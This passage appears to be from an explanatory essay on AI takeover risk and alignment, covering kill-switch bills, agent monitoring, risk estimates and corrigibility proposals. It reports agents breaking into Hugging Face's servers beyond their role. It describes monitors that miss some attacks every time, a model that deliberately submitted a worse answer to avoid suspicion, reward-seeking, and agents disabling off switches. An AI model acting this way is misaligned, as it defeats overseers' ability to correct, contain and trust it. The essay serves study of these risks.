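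*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for monitoring and prevention. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends.

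The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, while the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The mid-sized company in the rented-machines example would probably fall below the revenue threshold.

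Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the department, which is much too slow if an agent can copy its weights in hours. Reportable incidents do include early signs of danger, such as sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or concealing a capability from monitoring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The department could issue an order sooner if it learned of the danger another way.

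Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen dismiss the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. A mandatory switch could also become a target, because anyone who gained control of it could turn off systems that hospitals or utilities rely on. Colgan and colleagues make the more practical complaint that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

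### Noticing in time and being willing to act

Every shutdown plan depends on people detecting the danger first. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them if staff had believed the alert.

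Other results are less encouraging. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time but missed half of the 40 every time. A rogue system could evade the monitoring by finding one of the methods it always missed. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

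Someone then has to accept the cost of acting. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, according to Scientific American. At that rate, a site with New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity could earn $28 million to $34 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act's highest fine, for defying an emergency order, is $20 million a day. A company could usually stop one model without closing a whole site, and defying the government would have consequences beyond the fine. But if closing the site were the only way to stop an agent, the fine alone would be less than the earnings lost by obeying.

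OpenAI has tried to make hesitation less dangerous by requiring staff to pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. Stopping the agent would then no longer depend on a person being willing to act at the critical moment, but someone would have to decide beforehand how many false alarms customers should tolerate.

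## Is this a good reason to put alignment first?

The danger of an AI takeover is a good reason to do much more alignment research, even for people who think a takeover is unlikely. It is a weaker reason to put alignment ahead of security, slower development and law, because each of those could also prevent a takeover. The case for putting alignment first is strongest where the other remedies depend on it.

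### The argument

80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* gives a published version of the argument. It includes the claim that work on the problem is neglected and tractable, meaning that few people do it and that more of it would help. Applied to energy and compute, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems could one day take control of the energy and compute they run on, against people's will.
2. People might never be able to undo this.
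3. The barriers that stop today's systems will become less reliable as systems become more capable.
4. Training does not reliably give AI systems the aims that developers intend.
5. Researchers have to solve that problem before the dangerous systems exist.

Even if all five are true, they don't establish that alignment should come first. Alignment research would also have to work, and to prevent more harm than the alternatives for the same money.

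No known law of nature rules out a takeover, but today's systems could not carry one out. Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). An AI would have to get much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did several of these things, clumsily, but none of that would have helped them fight an army or deal with a broken transformer. Those obstacles could last for decades.

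Whether people could undo a takeover depends on what the AI controlled. They could eventually clear a botnet by wiping the infected machines, at great expense. But if an AI controlled the power stations, the chip factories and enough robots to maintain them, it would no longer need anything that people could withhold. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, argues that trial and error then stops working. When an inventor dies in a plane crash, others can improve the design, but nobody could learn from a failure that ended humanity. The argument is weaker if smaller failures of the same kind come first, because people can learn from those. The July attack, for example, led OpenAI to build a new monitor. The argument is stronger if a system behaves well until it can seize control, because there would be no small failures to learn from.

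The barriers also weaken at different rates. A more capable AI can find more ways around a monitor or a password, but greater capability won't connect an offline tank to the internet. Physical barriers weaken mainly when people automate the work, which they can choose not to do. Defenders also get better tools, since an AI that can find a security flaw for an attacker can find it for the owner first. But defenders who use AI to watch other AI need the watcher to report what it sees. If developers can't control the aims of the system being watched, they may not be able to control the watcher's either. As systems become too fast and numerous for people to watch, security will depend more on alignment.

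### Does training produce the intended aims?

The best recent evidence concerns reward-seeking. A model trained by reinforcement learning is reward-seeking if it works out what the grader, the program that scores it, will reward and does that, whatever its users or developers want. Ordinary tests can't distinguish this model from one with the intended aims, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

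In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to their supervisor or break it to finish the job.

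The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. With more training, the model's honesty had come to depend more on what it thought the grader rewarded, and the late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty would score well.

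The same thing happened with harmless matters of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two parties other than the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training. Højmark and colleagues also describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

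Developers normally correct a wrong goal by adding training examples in which it conflicts with the right one. For example, an agent that runs to the coin's old spot will lose points once developers move the coin. But a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly loses no points, however varied the examples are. Training may therefore teach it more about what graders reward without changing why it behaves well.

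Variety could even make the problem worse. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. In the simpler model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

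A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model tries to guess the grader's wishes in 1 per cent of its attempts, those attempts are 10 per cent more likely to succeed, and each round of training makes each approach more common in proportion to its success rate. After 50 rounds, the model would guess the grader's wishes in 54 per cent of its attempts. A trick that also started at 1 per cent, but gave the same advantage in only one of a hundred kinds of task, would rise to 1.05 per cent.

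There is evidence on the other side. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, but it weakens the assumption that all such training creates reward-seekers. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains lasted despite attempts to undermine them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a reward-seeker might pass many of those tests too. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) still lists as open questions whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail.

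The premise that training is unreliable is therefore well supported, at least for models that have had no safety training. But a model that seeks a grader's approval has no obvious reason to take over the world's power stations. Højmark and colleagues come closest to providing one when they warn that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the process that produces its reward. That process runs on particular servers, so the model would have a reason to control them, and perhaps to stop people from taking them back.

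### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of six steps in a similar argument would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The last column gives the overall probability if the step in that row were certain and the other five estimates stayed the same.

| Step | Carlsmith's figure | Total if this step were certain |
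|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced capabilities | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until people permanently lose power | 40% | 12.8% |
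| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.4% |

The six figures multiply to 5.1 per cent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) explains that "advanced capabilities" here means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10 per cent in May 2022. AI has advanced so much since then that the first two steps look far more likely than they did. Setting both to 100 per cent and keeping the other four figures the same gives 9.9 per cent.

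The two 40 per cent figures matter most. One is for the difficulty of alignment and the other for whether people could stop the systems after the damage began. The total would fall to 1.3 per cent if either were 10 per cent, and rise to 20.6 per cent if both were 80 per cent.

Carlsmith treated his answer as rough. The total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he used low and high figures for each step, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent "depending on my mood". He also left out disasters that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as people using obedient AI to do terrible things.

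Critics of this method say that splitting an event into enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to write 99 per cent beside a step, so they write 80. Three steps at 80 per cent give 51 per cent, but ten give 11. People may also forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done great damage by seeking power, people have probably been slow or careless, and that should raise the estimate for the next step. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps and again got about 5 per cent. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

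The argument can also start from the ways people might survive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if scientific obstacles keep AI weak, if people ban its development, if powerful systems have goals that stop them from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. If each of these has a 50 per cent chance of saving humanity after the ones before it have failed, the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, the chance of disaster is about 66 per cent. Anyone who thinks the risk is tiny should be able to say which way of surviving they are so confident in.

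### What probabilities do experts give?

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 per cent. When the question covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers. The survey also predates the AI agents of 2026.

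Some people who work on AI safety give much higher figures. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) compares this with two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

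These figures are for different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while Carlsmith's also covers people surviving but permanently losing power, at any time up to 2070. None is specifically the chance that AI seizes energy and compute. One expert told Axios that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". People who choose to work on AI safety are also more likely than average to think AI is dangerous, though they have usually thought about the question for longer.

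AI systems give a similar answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from a human survey. Nearly all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause, and longer reasoning hardly changed their estimates. The models learned from human writing, which includes many of these estimates, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

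### The sceptics' case

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, argues that there is "no rational basis" for concern about AI becoming smarter than people. In a video that Häggström quotes at length, Hattiangadi responds to the usual prediction that machines will build smarter machines until they surpass us. Hattiangadi says nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to perform to do that, because nobody knows how to build such a machine, and if people knew, they would have built one already.

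Häggström replies that this would rule out concern about any technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Einstein and Szilard would have had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939, because nobody had built one. AI developers also don't need to know the operations in advance. They can train a program to play Go better than any person without being able to write down how it chooses its moves. Hattiangadi's point is a better reason to distrust precise dates, such as 2030, than to ignore the possibility.

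*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more practical case. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, however fast it improves. They argue that companies will want proof that a system is reliable at small tasks before they trust it with large ones, so a machine that misread its orders as badly as Bostrom's paperclip maker would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on audits, monitoring, limited access and fail-safes, and would rather make society more resilient than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

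Much of this fits the evidence about armies and chip factories. Its weak point is assuming that good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones. That holds for a system that is merely clumsy, but a reward-seeker can pass every small test because it knows it is being graded, then behave differently when it isn't. Agents also don't always wait to be given access. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers even though Hugging Face had not given them any role there.

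Others object that the arguments are weak or distract from other problems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely because of the physical limits such a system would face. It argues that researchers can reduce the danger by working on the harms AI already does. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but think extreme scenarios get in the way of good governance. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, regards the fear of extinction as a distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. El Louadi also wrote that nobody had observed AI improving itself, but this is out of date. Amodei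 wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason progress had sped up since the summer.

Some of these aims don't compete with alignment. For example, a company that has to account for what its agents do will also have better records when one of them goes wrong. But money and political attention are limited, and a government whose only AI bill deals with superintelligence may not address discrimination or surveillance for years.

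The last charge is that extinction warnings benefit the companies that issue them. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, points out that frightened governments may pass rules that rich AI companies can afford to follow but new competitors can't. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story the industry itself has imposed.

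Self-interest is a good reason to check what a company says, but it doesn't make its warning false. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the industry's leaders may have selfish motives, but answer that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war were independent of the industry, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Jacob Coxon, whose warning Hubinger was supporting, had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of acting irresponsibly. The charge of self-interest is most useful for judging proposed remedies, because a company that profits from a rule may exaggerate how much safety it would bring, even if the danger is real.

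### Alignment compared with the other remedies

Carlsmith's estimate is the product of six probabilities. Halving any of them halves the total, so the calculation alone doesn't favor alignment. Alignment research mainly lowers the probability that systems that don't seek power will be hard to build. Security lowers the chances that power-seeking systems do great damage and that the damage grows into a takeover. Slower development delays the early steps, and law can change companies' incentives. To choose between these approaches, people need to know which probability they can lower most easily and which improvements will last.

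Security works even if nobody knows the AI's goals. A company that limits its agents' access to chips and login details is also safer from human thieves, so the money is well spent even if no AI ever tries to take over. But security has to keep working against increasingly capable systems, and cutting the power is a poor last resort once copies of the AI have spread. Laws can require companies to install protections they would rather not pay for, but they take years to pass and apply only within the country that passes them.

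Alignment is the only one of these remedies that aims to remove the motive for a takeover. If it worked, a system that could take over would not do so, and people could trust AI to guard other AI. But it is hard to know whether it has worked, because a reward-seeker may also do well in tests. A company that stopped investing in security because its models seemed aligned would be relying entirely on those tests.

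Combining the remedies makes such mistakes less dangerous. Suppose alignment fails 20 per cent of the time and security fails to contain a misaligned system 50 per cent of the time. The chance that both fail is 10 per cent. A company that cut alignment failures to 12 per cent but let security failures rise to 90 per cent would face a slightly higher risk of 10.8 per cent.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) raises a different objection, that much well-meant alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. For example, the methods that taught language models to follow instructions also made them popular products, and the profits paid for larger models. Nielsen also thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, rather than a system that escapes control. An AI that obeyed its users perfectly would still help those who wanted to build terrible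 weapons. These are reasons to choose alignment projects carefully and to keep working to prevent misuse. But a misaligned AI would still be dangerous, and someone has to solve misalignment if companies build superintelligent systems anyway.

### Amodei's plan to buy time

The last premise of the priority argument, that alignment work has to come before the dangerous systems, leaves open how long before. Amodei thinks the work can start too early. He writes that pausing AI development in 2023, as some people proposed, made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models, by contrast, do things that researchers need to understand.

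If he is right, alignment research is most valuable while models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from but not yet too capable to study safely. AI that helps build its successors could make that period very short. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He also wants time for public debate about how people use AI, but the reduction in risk comes mainly from the research.

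His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Some bank supervisors already work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic has committed itself to this step whatever its competitors do.
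- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking whether each side was complying.

Companies could keep training models, but they would have to take enough time to align and protect each one, and evaluators would have to confirm that they had. The agreements between companies are meant to stop any company from gaining an advantage by rushing. The agreements could also protect today's leading companies from competitors, as LaBossiere would expect. The evaluators offer some protection against this, because they could report that a company was slowing its rivals without doing the safety work.

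Slower progress would delay life-saving treatments. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would therefore be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent could easily believe that it would, but not someone who puts the whole risk at one in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent. The delay would also be wasted if companies used it to prepare their next products.

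### Does the argument need a high probability?

Most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes this comparison, and says that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a drug or a nuclear reactor either. The comparison fairly reflects how much risk people tolerate, but engineers estimate the risk of a crash from millions of flights, and there is no similar record for estimating the risk of an AI takeover.

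A much lower probability could still justify a large research programme. The table gives the average cost per life saved by a $10 billion programme. The calculation counts only the 8.2 billion people alive now and assumes that a takeover would kill all of them.

| Chance of a takeover | Programme removes 10% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $240 | $2,400 | $24,000 |
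| 0.1% | $12,000 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| 0.001% | $1.2 million | $12 million | $120 million |

American government agencies generally accept safety rules that cost up to about $10 million for each life they save. By that standard, the programme would be worthwhile even if the risk were one in a thousand and the research removed only a thousandth of it. The standard is stricter for a charitable donor, because the best malaria charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. The programme would do better than those charities only if the risk were substantial and the research removed a good part of it. Nobody knows how much of the risk $10 billion of alignment research would remove, and that uncertainty matters as much as the disagreement about probability.

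The argument therefore doesn't depend on concern for the far future, though such concern makes it much stronger. Benthall describes risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. In the extreme case, extinction exposes every human life until the Sun burns out. If extinction would prevent a thousand times as many future lives as there are people alive today, every cost in the table falls by a factor of a thousand, and even the highest becomes $120,000. With enough future people, almost any probability above zero would seem to justify the spending, and evidence about AI would hardly affect the answer. The argument based on people alive today is more modest, but it has the advantage that better evidence could prove it wrong.

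A takeover might also leave most people alive but powerless. The table would then overstate the number of deaths, but it also leaves out the harm of losing self-government. People who would risk their lives to avoid living under a human dictator might consider that loss nearly as bad as extinction, while for others it would depend on how the AI treated them.

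## What would alignment have to achieve to remove the motive?

An AI system would have no motive to seize energy and compute if it were content with the resources people gave it and accepted shutdown, even when it could get away with refusing. Researchers have proposed making AI systems uncertain about what people want, penalising them for gaining power, limiting how hard they pursue a goal, and making them indifferent to how long they run. Each idea works in simple models and has a known weakness. Developers of the leading AI systems in 2026 rely more on training them to follow written principles. These systems usually stop when told to, but less reliably when they can't check who sent the order.

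### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

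Suppose the plan is to use a hundred idle chips that belong to another team. The robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this would be worth 10 points to the person, and a 20 per cent chance that it would lose them 20, perhaps because the other team needs the chips for urgent work. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. A person who never made mistakes would approve the plan only if it was good, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average.

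The robot keeps its off switch because the person knows something the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the robot's other options if the person always chooses correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot also thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot would learn nothing from the switch if it were already certain of its goal, or if the switch went off at random.

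People do make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls to 4 when e is one third, and above that the robot does better by acting without permission. For a more confident robot, fewer mistakes are enough to make acting better. If p is the robot's confidence that the plan is good, waiting stops being the better choice when e reaches 2(1 − p) / (2 − p).

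| Confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not have an off switch that the toddler can use, because it can drive safely and the toddler can't. An AI much more capable than its operators might regard them the same way.

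Confidence is dangerous in an AI only when the AI is wrong, and the wrong kind of uncertainty doesn't remove that danger. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but must find out for itself what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are unhappy. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

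Developers can't solve this by making an AI doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the robot learns what the person wants only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what the person wants from them, and then decide what to do. Language models have such sources because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing.

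The game also assumes that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists as its first premise. Developers can't take this for granted, because training can produce aims that nobody intended. Uncertainty about human preferences can keep a system open to correction if it aims to satisfy them, but gives a system with some other aim no reason to care about them.

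### Penalties for gaining power

Another approach leaves the goal alone and charges the agent for becoming more powerful. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their version attainable utility preservation. They assume that developers will sometimes specify the wrong goal. An agent should therefore do its task while changing as little as possible how well it could pursue other goals, because one of those might turn out to be the right one. The agent's adjusted reward for taking action a in situation s is

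R(s, a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

R is the reward for the task itself. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could do at some unrelated goal after taking the action, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an agent with 10 chips can earn a reward of 5 for its task, or 6 if it takes 40 more chips from a neighbouring system. The table gives invented scores for how well it could then do at three other goals.

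| Unrelated goal | After doing nothing | After using its own chips | After taking 40 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a library | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| Sorting photographs | 20 | 19 | 50 |
| Simulating proteins | 30 | 28 | 70 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 4 | 90 |
| Change divided by 60 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.5 |

If λ is 1, the agent scores 4.93 with only its own chips and 4.5 with extra chips taken from its neighbour, so it doesn't take them. If λ is 0.5, the scores are 4.97 and 5.25, so it does. The penalty prevents the theft only when λ is above about 0.7.

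The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so the agent is also penalized for avoiding a shutdown. Developers don't have to guess which goals matter. In one test by Turner and colleagues, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent unwanted side effects.

Those tests took place in five gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. An agent that could perfectly predict the consequences of its actions several steps ahead passed all five tests, including one in which it had to leave its off switch alone. A simpler version that learned by trial and error failed that test. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. It therefore treated disabling the switch as gaining one extra step of running time, when the real effect was to keep running indefinitely instead of shutting down. With the discount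 rate used in the experiment, this made the penalty for disabling the switch 250 times too small.

Small design choices also had odd effects. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. Some versions of the agent measured their impact against a world in which they had never acted. The vase broke in that world, so they rescued it, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break.

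Raising the penalty doesn't solve these problems. The trial-and-error agent left its off switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those settings it never finished its tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system is in use, which guarantees a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. Such a limit would suit small, frequent harms such as borrowing chips, but it is less reassuring for a takeover, which has to happen only once.

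Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalties. If an AI wants to deceive its programmers and they add a penalty for deception, the AI has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They point out that nobody would fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Attainable utility preservation is less exposed to this objection than a list of forbidden acts, because it penalises extra power however the agent gets it. But the trial-and-error agent could disable its off switch for a tiny penalty, which shows that an error in measuring power can work as a loophole.

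### Pursuing a goal less hard

A satisficing agent, like the earlier one that settled for a 95 per cent chance of solving its problem, stops looking once it finds a plan that is good enough, and that plan may be dangerous.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to deal with this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a collection of plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as records of what human traders do. It ranks them by expected profit, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q, which might be the best 10 per cent. If q is 100 per cent, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser that can choose only from plans people might have made.

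The random choice limits the danger. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains, a quantilizer chooses any plan at most 1/q times as often as it occurs in the original collection. The same factor limits the average cost:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the original plans) / q

If human plans cause an average of $2 of damage that the profit figures leave out, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of those plans causes at most $20 on average. If one in a million human plans for a computing job involves breaking into a data centre, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 jobs on average, whereas a maximiser would choose it every time if it scored highest. But if a company ran a million jobs with the quantilizer, there could still be up to 100 break-ins.

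The limit weakens quickly if the agent chooses each step separately. If it picks from the top tenth at every step, a dangerous sequence of three steps can become 1,000 times as likely as it was among people, and one of ten steps can become 10 billion times as likely. Choosing whole plans avoids this compounding, but developers then need a collection of safe plans for jobs that may last weeks.

A quantilizer picks at random from the better plans in a trusted set, but it is not obvious where its designers would find such a set. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe, but leaves open where a trustworthy heap would come from. Records of human work are a safer source than an AI's own ideas, but they contain few examples of plans beyond human ability. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable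 Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also extends the results on power-seeking to quantilizers, so optimizing less strongly doesn't remove the tendency unless the original plans are good.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments: a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The score in each left out part of what the designer wanted. In pinball, for instance, an agent could win points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three environments, quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the flawed score. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players only with the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help.

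Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid such limits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that optimising less strongly would restrict an agent's planning in every task, and doesn't expect the safety gained to justify the loss of performance. It is more favourable to training that gives an agent no credit for results beyond a set horizon, and so no reason to take a server today for a benefit next month. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method, combined with human approval of each step, could prevent language-model agents from learning some multi-step cheating strategies. However, a person then has to recognise good steps without seeing how they turn out, which gets harder as companies give agents longer projects.

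### Accepting shutdown

Corrigibility concerns how a system responds to correction, whatever its goal. Soares and colleagues give four conditions. A corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. An AI that met all four would give up a data centre when people asked for it back, even if keeping the chips would serve its goal.

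The obvious way to build such a system is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses a button, but Soares and colleagues prove that the size of the reward causes a problem. Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it keeps working, and there is a 50 per cent chance that people will press the button. By giving up 5 points of work, which it loses only if it keeps running, it can change the chance of a press to either 10 or 90 per cent.

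| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 91.5 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 125 | 100.5 | 144.5 |

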